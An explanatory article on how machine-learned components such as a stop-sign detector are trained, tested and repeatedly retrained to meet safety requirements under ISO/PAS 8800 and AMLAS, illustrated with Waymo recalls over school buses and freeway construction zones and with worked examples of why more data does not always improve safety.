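# Retraining AI systems to meet safety requirements, and how far the result can be controlled

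## How is an AI component trained and tested against a safety requirement?

An AI component is a machine-learned part of a larger product. It may find pedestrians in a car's camera images or mark suspicious tissue on a hospital scan. Engineers collect examples rather than write rules for recognising a pedestrian, and a training procedure fits a mathematical function, the model, to those examples. If the component performs too poorly to be safe, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct, so the engineers change the examples or the procedure and train again. This retraining is the usual way to make an AI component meet its safety requirements, but it is less precise than editing a program because a new round of training can change answers that nobody meant to change.

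A safety requirement is a testable statement of what a component must do, or how often it may fail, for the whole system to be acceptably safe. For AI in road vehicles, the reference document is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known to engineers as ISO/PAS 8800 (PAS stands for "publicly available specification"). Work on a full series of standards has only begun, and the project for ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* entered the committee's programme on 7 October 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 extends two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming mistake. ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but handle some situations badly. A detector that overlooks a sign in fog falls under ISO 21448, because no part of it has malfunctioned.

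ISO/PAS 8800 sets no error rate. ISO explains that uses of AI in cars differ too much for one set of detailed requirements, so each project has to make its own argument, generally called a safety case. This is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the specification's life cycle starts with this argument and the safety requirements, then moves on to the data and the model, and is iterative throughout. It builds on the V-model, an older engineering scheme in which each level of requirements on the way down has a matching level of tests on the way up.

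### From missed signs to a requirement on each frame

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows one component through this life cycle for BSI, the British standards body. The component, which detects stop signs for a self-driving car, is an illustration rather than a fielded product. The example covers one pass through the process, which Hawkins expects to be highly iterative in a real development.

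Conventional software first cleans up each image from the car's video camera and may reject one that is too dark or noisy. The detector then draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each object it finds and attaches a label such as "stop sign". Its results go into a database of nearby objects, together with information from other sensors, and a decision component uses the database to steer and brake. The whole system has to work within its operational design domain, meaning the conditions (roads, weather, light, users) it is designed for. Here the domain includes British road signs, fog and rain.

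Safety engineers start with a requirement on the whole car by deciding how many stop signs it may miss per 1,000 miles. They then use the number of stop signs a car meets in that distance to work out the permitted probability of missing any one of them. The camera captures many frames of each sign as the car approaches, and the decision component does not need a detection in every frame. The engineers therefore decide how many frames are enough, and how far from the sign the detections must come for the car to stop without harsh braking, given its top speed and how well it brakes on a bad surface. The first safety requirement on the detector is then that it must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

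At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in just under six seconds. A camera that takes ten frames a second (an assumed rate) would record about 58 frames in that time, and a detector with a 95% success rate could fail on three of them. If those failures are scattered, they hardly matter. But a detector that is perfect on nineteen signs and fails on every frame of the twentieth, perhaps because a branch half covers it, also scores 95%. The overall percentage does not show how many signs the detector would miss, because that depends on whether the failures are scattered or fall on the same sign.

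Two further requirements limit false detections and errors in position. A car that brakes for a sign that is not there risks a rear-end collision. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same example, sets the limit on false detections at less than 1% in each frame. At ten frames a second, a detector right at that limit would make a false detection about every ten seconds, so the decision component should not brake on the basis of a single frame. The other requirement is that the detector place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, so that a sign that applies only to an exit road does not stop traffic on the motorway.

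*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 takes the hardest step for granted, because it assumes somebody has already divided the risk allowed for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, no such division exists for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself under set conditions and a human takes over on request. The stop-sign example somewhat supports this objection. Hawkins refers to a permitted number of missed signs but never gives the number, so nobody can use it to recompute the 95%.

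The requirements are still provisional at this stage, because later design work, tests and safety analysis may require the team to refine both them and the description of the operating conditions. The team must also report every known weakness of the detector, and the conditions that trigger it, to the engineers responsible for the whole car, who can then add protection elsewhere.

### A score for the model

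The people who train the model can do little with requirements stated in metres and miles. They need a number they can compute from a set of labelled images. Hawkins chooses mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors that has three components.

Recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real signs. To decide whether a detection is correct, the scorer calculates the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted box and the box a human drew, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 40 by 40 pixels and the predicted one is 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, which gives 0.6. A common rule counts a detection as correct if this ratio is at least 0.5.

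A detector also gives each detection a confidence score, and the user sets the minimum score for accepting a detection. Lowering this threshold lets in more real signs and usually more false ones. Plotting precision p against recall r for every threshold gives a curve, and average precision is the area under it, ∫ p(r) dr from 0 to 1. A perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision is the mean of this value over all object classes, so with stop signs alone it equals the average precision for that class.

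The model must achieve a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. A companion robustness requirement says that it must keep this score across listed ranges of six features, so that a good average doesn't hide poor performance in one condition, such as a sign behind a branch. Rain and fog each range from none to high, the glare angle has four settings, and the ambient light is normal, bright or dark. The sign may be up to 50% hidden and may have minor or severe damage.

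The weak point is the link between the 0.90 limit and the three requirements above it. One score combines misses, false alarms and misplaced boxes, so different mixtures of the three can produce the same value. Hawkins therefore asks the team to justify the limit by calculating real distances from the video images and showing that a box poor enough to break the 0.90 limit would also break the 1.2-metre limit. He describes that calculation but does not carry it out. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise metrics for such requirements as one of the open questions.

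### Data requirements, and a shortage of rain

Programmers write ordinary software to a specification. For an AI component, the data take over much of the specification's role, so they need requirements of their own. Hawkins groups these under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. For relevance, the images must resemble those the car's own camera will take, and the signs must be British. For accuracy, each box must enclose the whole sign, even where something hides part of it. For balance, each sign must have the same number of examples. For completeness, the examples must cover every viable combination of the six features.

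The collection in the example has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, taken on German roads with a different camera. It needs many changes to meet the requirements. The team accepts the camera because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable, but removes signs that do not exist in Britain. It also drops some speed-limit signs because they are too common, and merges warning signs for particular animals into one class because they are too rare. A detector trained on the merged class cannot tell one animal warning from another.

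Completeness is the hardest of the four. The six features, at three or four levels each, make 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 across the 43 classes of sign. That is more than the number of images in the collection, although some of the combinations will not occur in practice. When the team counts its images by feature, it finds too few with heavy rain. This is the first check in the example that makes the team redo earlier work. The team creates synthetic images by adding fog to existing pictures with simple mathematical models, and rain and glare with generative AI. Team members then inspect a random sample of these images to see whether they are realistic.

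The images end up in three separate sets.

- Development data serve to build the model. Part of this set is for training, and part is for frequent checks while training is under way.
- Internal test data let the developers judge a finished candidate on images that played no part in building it. In the example they are 20% of the images of each class.
- Verification data serve for the final, independent examination. People outside the development team compile them, and the developers do not get to see them.

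*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), the method's original handbook, explains why verification data are kept from developers. A developer who knows which image the model fails on can add that image to the training data and find a model that gets it right. The new model may still fail on every similar scene, and the test would no longer show it. Verification data are also deliberately chosen to over-represent extremes, and combinations such as fog, poor light and a half-hidden sign, which data collected from normal driving would hardly contain.

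The verification set also contains synthetic images. If the same tools generate the rain in both the training and verification images, a good result partly measures how well the model has adapted to those tools. Hawkins and colleagues ask developers to identify the gaps between simulation and reality and to demonstrate that these gaps do not matter for safety. For heavy rain, that would require at least some real photographs of it.

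### Training and the choice among candidates

The kind of model used here is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes an image as input and outputs the set of boxes and labels. A full high-definition image contains just over six million numbers, but the software scales it down first. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs agree with the labels that humans supplied.

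In symbols, the development data are pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), where x is an image and y its correct labels. The model is a function h with weights w. A loss function L gives a number for how wrong each output is, and training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

(1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The procedure computes the loss on a small batch of images, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and goes on to the next batch. The formula does not include the requirement's figures of 80 metres and 0.90. Training lowers an average error on the images used, and developers find out afterwards whether the result meets the safety requirement. A common problem is overfitting, when a model does well on its development data and badly on new images.

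The detector in the example is a YOLO ("you only look once") model, a type developers have used in self-driving systems before. The team continues training a network from an autonomous truck rather than starting with random weights, reasoning that the two vehicles meet similar scenes. The team records this choice and the reasons for it in a development log.

Training involves chance, so repeated runs give different models. The team trains many candidates, runs them on the internal test data, and keeps those that reach 0.90 under all the listed conditions. Among these it looks for a candidate that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other has fewer false alarms without also having more misses. Usually several qualify, and the team chooses between them by comparing what happens on the road when the detector misses a sign in one frame with what happens when it reports a sign that isn't there.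 The best of many candidates on one test set will owe a little of its score to luck, which is another reason to test the chosen candidate on images that had no influence on the choice.

### The check in fog

Fog is particularly difficult for the camera in this car. Hawkins aims for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. To test this, the examiners add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the verification images and look for the level at which the score drops below 0.90. The selected model scores at least 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

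Paterson and colleagues use a tool called DeepCert, which can supply mathematical proof as well as test results. They say the proof shows that no haze below a given level will change the model's label for any image in the verification set. The proof does not cover images outside the set, and it does not cover the position of the boxes, for which they would use a different technique.

Paterson and colleagues argue that the robustness requirement is met if 0.5 is more haze than the car will encounter in normal operation. Checking this requires converting the haze scale to real fog, for instance in metres of visibility, which the example doesn't do. Four years earlier, Hawkins and colleagues had made the general point that a proven tolerance is meaningful only after somebody translates it into terms that matter for the system. The comparison with a human driver would also need figures for human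 drivers in the same fog.

If real fog does exceed 0.5, the team can add foggy images to the data, change the design or the training, or tighten or add requirements on the model. It can also renegotiate what the car has to do, so that the system only needs to operate up to a certain density of fog. This meets the safety requirement by shrinking the operational design domain, without changing the model.

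### AMLAS, the method behind the example

The example follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which the University of York published in 2021, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. AMLAS has six stages. The first defines what the component does, in which system, and which safety requirements it must meet. The other five cover, in order, the requirements on the model, the data, the training, the verification, and the deployment in the real product. Each stage contributes part of the safety case, and a "Feedback and Iterate" thread connects all six.

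According to Hawkins and colleagues, if no candidate model passes the internal tests, the team must go back to the data, the requirements on the model, or both. In one of their examples, a model is less accurate than expected. The developers look through the images it got wrong, find that a disproportionate number show bright sunlight, and collect more images like these. The problem is unusually easy to diagnose in this case. Hawkins and colleagues warn that it is generally hard to tell how to change a model to fix a problem found in testing, which is a large part of why one round is rarely enough.

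A failure in verification can reopen the same stages, and so can deployment. The stop-sign detector has to run on a small computer in the car, where the software stores each weight with fewer digits. The deployed model therefore differs slightly from the one that passed, so Paterson and colleagues have verification repeated on the car's own hardware. They also have the deployment stage repeated for every later update.

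A team may also have to return to an earlier stage after the product is in use. Paterson and colleagues report on a system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer. Clinical use exposed a hazard that nobody had listed during design. The system could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue on its map. No accuracy score for the classification would have revealed this. The team had to reopen the hazard analysis, which comes at the start of the process.

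The evidence for AMLAS is modest. Teams have applied it to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, a wildfire alert and a program that recommends doses for patients with sepsis, which shows that engineers can carry it out in quite different fields. Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating how effective it is. It mainly covers supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples, as in the stop-sign case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) includes the criticism that AMLAS concentrates on assurance during development.

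### From scratch, from existing weights, or in use

When one of these returns leads to a new model, the team can retrain from scratch or fine-tune the old model. Retraining from scratch starts from random weights and uses the full revised dataset. Fine-tuning continues training the existing weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. It takes less computation, and it carries over whatever the old model learned, whether or not the team wants it. The stop-sign detector began in much this way, with the truck's weights. The claim that these weights suit a car is a reason to try them, but tests have to confirm it.

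In both cases the work happens offline, so the team can examine a finished version with fixed weights before any car receives it. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes this way of updating a deployed system, offline maintenance, from online learning, in which the weights keep changing while the product is in operation. The difference matters for the safety case because a verification result applies to one particular set of weights. If a detector altered its own weights on the road, the version that held 0.90 in the haze would no longer be the one in use. AMLAS deals mainly with offline learning, and ISO puts retraining in the same clause as revalidation, renewed approval and redeployment.

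## Why does it take repeated rounds to meet the requirement?

One round of training rarely produces a model that meets its safety requirement. Developers have only indirect control over what the model learns, and the score they train it on can leave out part of the hazard. They also discover some of the situations in which it fails only during testing or after deployment.

### Control through examples

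Engineers have to change a neural network's behavior through the training examples and the loss function. They cannot write a rule like "wait for the school bus" into the network's weights, and they generally cannot identify which weights are responsible for such a rule.

An invented example shows how loose this control is. A training set has 9,900 images in clear weather and 100 in thick fog, and training could produce either of two detectors. Detector A has an average loss of 0.10 on the clear images and 2.0 on the foggy ones, while detector B has 0.12 on the clear images and 0.30 on the foggy ones. Over the whole set, A averages 0.119 and B averages 0.122, so training favours A, although B is far better in fog and only slightly worse in clear weather. If the safety requirement covers fog, the first round fails to meet it even though the training procedure worked correctly.

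The team can respond by counting each foggy image five times. The average losses become 0.191 for A and 0.129 for B, so training now favours B. Any factor above about 1.2 would have been enough, but calculating that requires the losses of both detectors, which a real team learns only by training both. A much larger factor might spoil the results in clear weather. So the team picks a factor, trains, tests and adjusts, and needs several rounds even when it knows precisely what it wants.

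### A score in place of the hazard

The team is often also wrong about what to train for. Two pedestrian detectors may each miss 2 people in 100, but one misses people on the pavement 90 metres away and the other misses people stepping off the kerb 10 metres ahead. A score that counts every miss equally rates the detectors the same. Engineers who notice the difference in a driving test can give nearby people more weight in the loss and retrain. But distance is only a rough measure of danger, since a cyclist 40 metres away who is about to cross the car's path may matter more than somebody standing still at 10 metres. So after the next test, the engineers may change how they score misses again and retrain.

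A component can also do its own job correctly while the car does the wrong thing. On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Waymo described the event in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its notice to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) of a safety recall, meaning a formal remedy of a defect. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, which would have counted as a success in a test of flood detection, but it slowed down and drove on.

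The same day, Waymo used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to keep them away from fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding, while it worked on a final remedy. This narrowed the operational design domain, as the team in the stop-sign example does when it excludes dense fog.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, the standard that covers cases such as a system overlooking a sign in fog, sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the system behaves safely in the scenario and whether the team knows about the scenario.

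| | Known to the team | Unknown to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Area 1: the team has tested it and the system copes | Area 4: the system would cope, but nobody has checked |
| Unsafe | Area 2: the team has found a failure | Area 3: a failure that nobody has found yet |

The team can work on area 2 directly, by changing the system or by restricting where it operates. Area 3 is harder because nobody can write a test for a scenario they haven't thought of. The team has to search for such scenarios with long test drives, varied simulations and monitoring after release. It cannot show that area 3 is empty, but the standard only requires it to argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

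Finding a failure on a test drive moves a scenario from area 3 (unknown and unsafe) to area 2 (known and unsafe). A successful correction moves it to area 1 (known and safe), and the team needs a new test to confirm this. Retraining can also make a scenario in area 1 unsafe again. The team will go on believing that the system handles that scenario safely until somebody repeats the old test.

### A thousand rare situations

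To estimate how long the search takes, suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare situation, such as a mattress in the lane or a loose horse, and that a car meets each kind once per million miles on average, independently of the others. The number of times the car meets any one kind in m million miles then follows a Poisson distribution with mean m. The probability of never meeting that kind is e^(−m), so the expected number of kinds still unseen is 1,000 × e^(−m). The table gives rounded values.

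| Miles driven | Kinds still unseen | New kinds found in the last million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 368 (37%) | 632 |
| 2 million | 135 (14%) | 233 |
| 3 million | 50 (5%) | 86 |
| 4 million | 18 (2%) | 31 |

The team finds a new kind about every 1,600 miles in the first million miles, but only about every 32,000 miles in the fourth million.

Suppose each round consists of a million miles of driving followed by retraining, that the retraining perfectly corrects every kind the cars have met, and that a car always fails on a kind that is new to it. Before the first round there are 1,000 failures per million miles, or one every 1,000 miles. After three rounds there is one every 20,000 miles, and after seven there is slightly less than one per million. Each round takes the same amount of driving and removes 63% of the remaining failures, so the first round prevents 632 failures per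 million miles and the fourth prevents 31.

Preventing those 31 failures may still be worth the expense. Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). At that mileage, the fourth round would prevent about 63 failures a week. The number of rounds also depends on the requirement. A team needs three rounds to meet a limit of one failure per 20,000 miles and seven to meet a limit of one per million.

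Some real situations are much rarer than others, which makes the later rounds even less productive. Suppose that 500 of the kinds each occur once per million miles and the other 500 each occur once per 100 million. After 10 million miles, the cars have almost certainly met all of the more frequent kinds, but about 452 of the rarer ones remain unseen. Together, those 452 cause about 4.5 failures per million miles. Another 10 million miles of driving, with perfect corrections, would lower that rate only to about 4.1. By then, engineers may learn more from inventing situations and staging them in simulation or on a test track than from more driving.

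A fleet in service encounters situations that test programmes are unlikely to reveal. If the fleet drives two million miles a week, a situation that occurs once in 100 million miles happens about once a year, with passengers and other road users present.

The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that every correction works and that no correction or new release harms anything that worked before. Neither assumption held for how Waymo's taxis behaved around school buses.

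### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a folding arm, and drivers must wait while children get on or off. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped at such a bus. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, close to students getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on a single media report. Given how many miles the fleet was driving, the agency considered it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

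Waymo explained the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software already had features to stop the taxis from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet received it in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting taxi as an obstruction to the school bus and moved it out of the way, past the extended stop arm. The features for priority vehicles had not caused this problem until the prediction method changed.

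Engineers usually judge a prediction method by how closely its forecasts match what other road users then do. Such a score would not measure whether the taxi stays where it is. Waymo does not say how it scored the new method, so it is unclear whether the August version scored better than the previous one.

In October Waymo's engineers traced a rise in taxis passing school buses to this behaviour. On 30 October a company committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release, and all affected vehicles received it between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises keeping out of a bus's way over staying stopped while the bus's lights flash or its stop arm is out. On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board decided on a safety recall of 3,067 vehicles. By then the company knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour, dated between 25 September and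 14 November, and of no collisions.

The August release may not account for every incident. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had counted six cases since May. If any of the six happened before 20 August, the new prediction method cannot have caused it.

The failure was also rare enough that a sizeable test could miss it. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said in January that the taxis safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). If the figure was 2,000 a week in the autumn, the seven weeks of citations cover about 14,000 encounters, or fewer than one citation per 1,000. At that rate, a test with 300 school buses would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of finding no violation.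 The true violation rate was probably higher, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and report it.

Violations continued after the correction. On 19 December, nine days after Waymo filed its recall report, a bus camera in Austin, Texas, filmed a taxi that slowed but did not fully stop while an adult and a child crossed in front of it. The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin* reports at least 22 recorded violations there for the school year. By late January the Austin school district had documented 23, according to Blad, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, had opened an inquiry.

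Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it had meanwhile worked with the district on "a collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). It also said its performance had improved materially since the update.

At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a taxi in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The software then sent a remote human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the taxi drove past the extended stop arms. Better recognition might have made the question unnecessary. But the requirement applies to the whole system, including the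 assistant, and retraining the model does not correct the assistant's mistakes.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the incidents occurred after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The agency also wants to find out what caused the incidents that followed the correction, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

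Most of the incidents happened after the correction, so it did not end the problem, but it may have reduced how often they occurred. Most of the fleet had run the faulty version for about two months, whereas almost a year passed between the correction and the query, so the rate could have fallen a good deal. To find out whether it did, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the taxis met before and after the correction. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of such encounters in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

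Waymo replied to the new query that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is better than the result of the first correction, and later rounds of work may have succeeded. However, the figure counts citations rather than violations, and the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

Waymo and the Austin district also apply different requirements. Waymo compares its taxis with human drivers, and its Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus as a Waymo taxi. The district wants no violations and asked Waymo to stay off the roads while school buses were picking up and dropping off students. A version that meets Waymo's standard could need several more rounds to meet the district's.

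### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana had just called the Atlanta incident an "edge case", a rare situation at the limits of what a system can handle, and said that freeways have different edge cases. Baron, in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, also reports that construction and police activity came up as examples of the differences; both later caused trouble.

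On 11 April 2026 one Waymo taxi in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May seven taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles.

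According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or did both. The two faults need different corrections. Better recognition could help if the software missed the zone. But if it recognised the cones and steered between them to avoid something else, it ranked the hazards wrongly, and recognising cones more reliably would not have kept the taxi out. The same type of conflict occurred at the school bus, where a sensible aim overrode a more important one.

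The remedy addressed both by improving the recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority relative to other hazards, and making the taxis slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. It began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

On 5 November three taxis drove into a construction zone again, this time on US 101 near Burlingame. Waymo said the encounters there caused no injuries or collisions. The next day another taxi tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department pointed out that the incidents had occurred despite the corrective actions after May (CBS News, *California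 DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then suspended its freeway rides in every city (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

In the calculation above, a team that has met one example of a kind of situation has dealt with the whole kind. Construction zones vary too much for that. They include a closed ramp in Phoenix and a row of cones beside a moving lane in California, and a correction that works for one may do nothing for the other. In ISO 21448's terms, the category was known before the freeway service began, but the particular scenarios in which the taxis failed may not have been. Alternatively, the taxis may have failed in November for the same reason as in May, in which case the June remedy was incomplete.

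### Retraining in the public documents

Waymo does not mention retraining in its recall reports on school buses and construction zones. It describes software changes and updates, and "changes to the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents" in the August release. A new method could be a retrained network, a network of a different design, or handwritten code. In its statement about the light patterns in Austin, Waymo also does not say whether it used the recordings for training, testing, or neither.

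In its information request of December 2025, NHTSA told Waymo to list every relevant design change since March 2020, describe it in detail and give the reason for it. A full answer would probably show which changes involved retraining. The published accounts of the two recalls are good evidence that correcting a driving system can take several rounds and that a change in one place can cause a failure in another, but they do not support any conclusion about the effect of added training data.

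### Specification or iteration

A serious objection to relying on repeated rounds at all is that a team that only tests and corrects learns only about the cases it happened to try. Conventional safety engineering begins with a full specification of correct behaviour and checks the product against it. A team that only tests and corrects also has no clear point at which to stop, and it may fit each new version to the latest failures without solving the underlying problem. If it continues the process after release, its test cases come from the public's use of the system.

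The school bus case seems to support this, because the rule is short and public. The Texas law that the NTSB cites requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. Waymo could have learned this without driving two million miles a week. If it had written down that this rule takes priority over keeping out of a bus's way, and had checked every release against it, the August version might never have reached the public. Waymo may well have done both, since its report does not describe the tests the August release went through. If it did, the rule and the check failed to catch the problem.

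The usual explanation is that engineers use machine learning for tasks that nobody can fully specify. The Texas rule applies to "a school bus with its signals on". To specify that fully, somebody would have to define it in camera pixels for every angle, kind of light, flashing pattern and vehicle that might block the view. Engineers instead train a neural network on examples, and because no finite set of examples covers every case, they have to keep looking for the ones they lack.

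Each side is right about a different part of the car. What the car should do once it has recognised a school bus is largely a matter of rules, which people can write down, argue about and test software against. But to get the car to recognise the bus, the team depends on examples and repeated rounds of training. Even the rules take more work than they seem to, because they have to be ranked against each other. "Do not hold up a bus" and "stay put for a school bus" are both reasonable, and the trouble began when both applied. With 50 such rules, 1,225 pairs could conflict, and engineers are likely to discover some of those conflicts only in testing.

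A partial specification therefore reduces the number of rounds but does not eliminate the need for them. In the stop-sign project in the previous section, engineers specify how often the detector must succeed and what the data must cover, but rely on training for the detector to learn what a stop sign looks like. Similarly, NHTSA asked Waymo for the criteria by which the software or a remote assistant decides that a taxi may proceed despite a stopped school bus. Waymo can write such criteria without being able to define what a school bus looks like.

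## Does more data always make a model safer?

More training data usually lowers a model's average error, but it does not always make the model safer. New examples can improve performance in the case a team collected them for but worsen it in another, and sometimes they also raise the average error. The result depends largely on where the examples come from and whether the model can distinguish them from the existing training data.

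### The usual case

A scaling curve plots a model's error against the number of training examples. On many tasks it roughly follows the formula

E(n) ≈ E∞ + a·n^(−b)

where n is the number of examples, E∞ is the error that remains however much data the team adds, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. If b is 0.3 (an assumed value), ten times as much data halves the part of the error that data can remove.

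Two recent medical imaging papers report better results with more data. *Chest X-ray Foundation Model with Global and Local Representations Integration* (2025) describes a network that first learns general features of chest X-rays without disease labels, a stage called pretraining. When its developers enlarged the pretraining collection from 207,000 X-rays to about a million, the network's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) improved by 3.4% to 6.8% on four test collections and by 30.7% on a fifth. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports the same trend for head scans. On one of its test collections, though, going from 10% to 30% of the data changed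 little, and only the full set brought a clear gain.

These scaling curves average over all test cases, so they can show improvement even when a model gets worse on some of them. Suppose 5% of a detector's test images show people in the dark. If its error rate rises from 10% to 15% on these images and falls from 3% to 2% on the rest, the overall rate still falls, from 3.35% to 2.65%.

The curves also rest on the assumption that the mix of examples stays the same. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) point out that most claims about scaling come from settings where all the data, including the test data, come from one unchanging source. A team that retrains a model to correct a failure changes the mix by adding the kind of example the model got wrong.

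### Day images and night images

An invented model shows what a changed mix can do. It has a single adjustable number, w, and gives w as its answer to every image. The best value is 0 for day images and 1 for night images, and the training data contain 900 day images and 100 night images. Training minimises the total squared error:

900·w² + 100·(1 − w)²

The minimum is at w = 0.1, the share of night images. The error is 0.1² = 0.01 on a day image and 0.9² = 0.81 on a night image. The team considers the night result unacceptable and adds 800 night images. Both kinds are now equally common, so w becomes 0.5 and the error is 0.25 on each. Night error has fallen by more than two thirds, but if 90% of the images the model processes in use are day images, the average error has risen from 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 to 0.25.

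All 800 new images had correct labels, but they gave this model no new information. Counting each original night image nine times would also have given w = 0.5. Collecting more data cannot keep both errors below 0.2, because night error is that low only when w is above 0.55, and day error only when w is below 0.45.

Which version is safer depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If night and day errors are equally harmful, the first version is better. If a night error is more than about four times as harmful as a day error, the second version does less harm in total, despite its higher average error.

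A model that can tell day from night avoids the trade-off. If it has a light sensor and a separate adjustable number for each of the two readings, training sets the numbers to 0 and 1, which eliminates both errors. If the sensor misreads one image in ten, part of the trade-off returns.

| Model | Training images (day + night) | Day error | Night error | Average in use (90% day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
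| One number | 900 + 100 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| One number | 900 + 900 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Two numbers, sensor 90% correct | 900 + 100 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Two numbers, sensor 90% correct | 900 + 900 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Two numbers, perfect sensor | either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A large neural network doesn't need a separate brightness sensor, because brightness is visible in the image and the network has enough weights to treat dark scenes differently. A small network may fail to separate dark scenes from bright ones, and a car's computer may only be able to run a small one. A network may also fail if developers retrain only its last layer. No network can separate two cases if the image lacks the information that distinguishes them.

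The essay *Adding data to ML and AI training sets is like yanking on a blanket* compares a model at its limit to a blanket too small for the people under it. In its illustration, the blanket covers 12 of 16 coloured circles. Pulling it over the uncovered yellow and green circles exposes two pink and two orange ones, so it still covers only 12. A team whose model has reached this limit needs a different model or new inputs that distinguish the cases. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) measured such a loss in programs that classify fragments of genetic code. Adding good-quality training fragments of a kind absent from the test data made the programs perform worse on that test.

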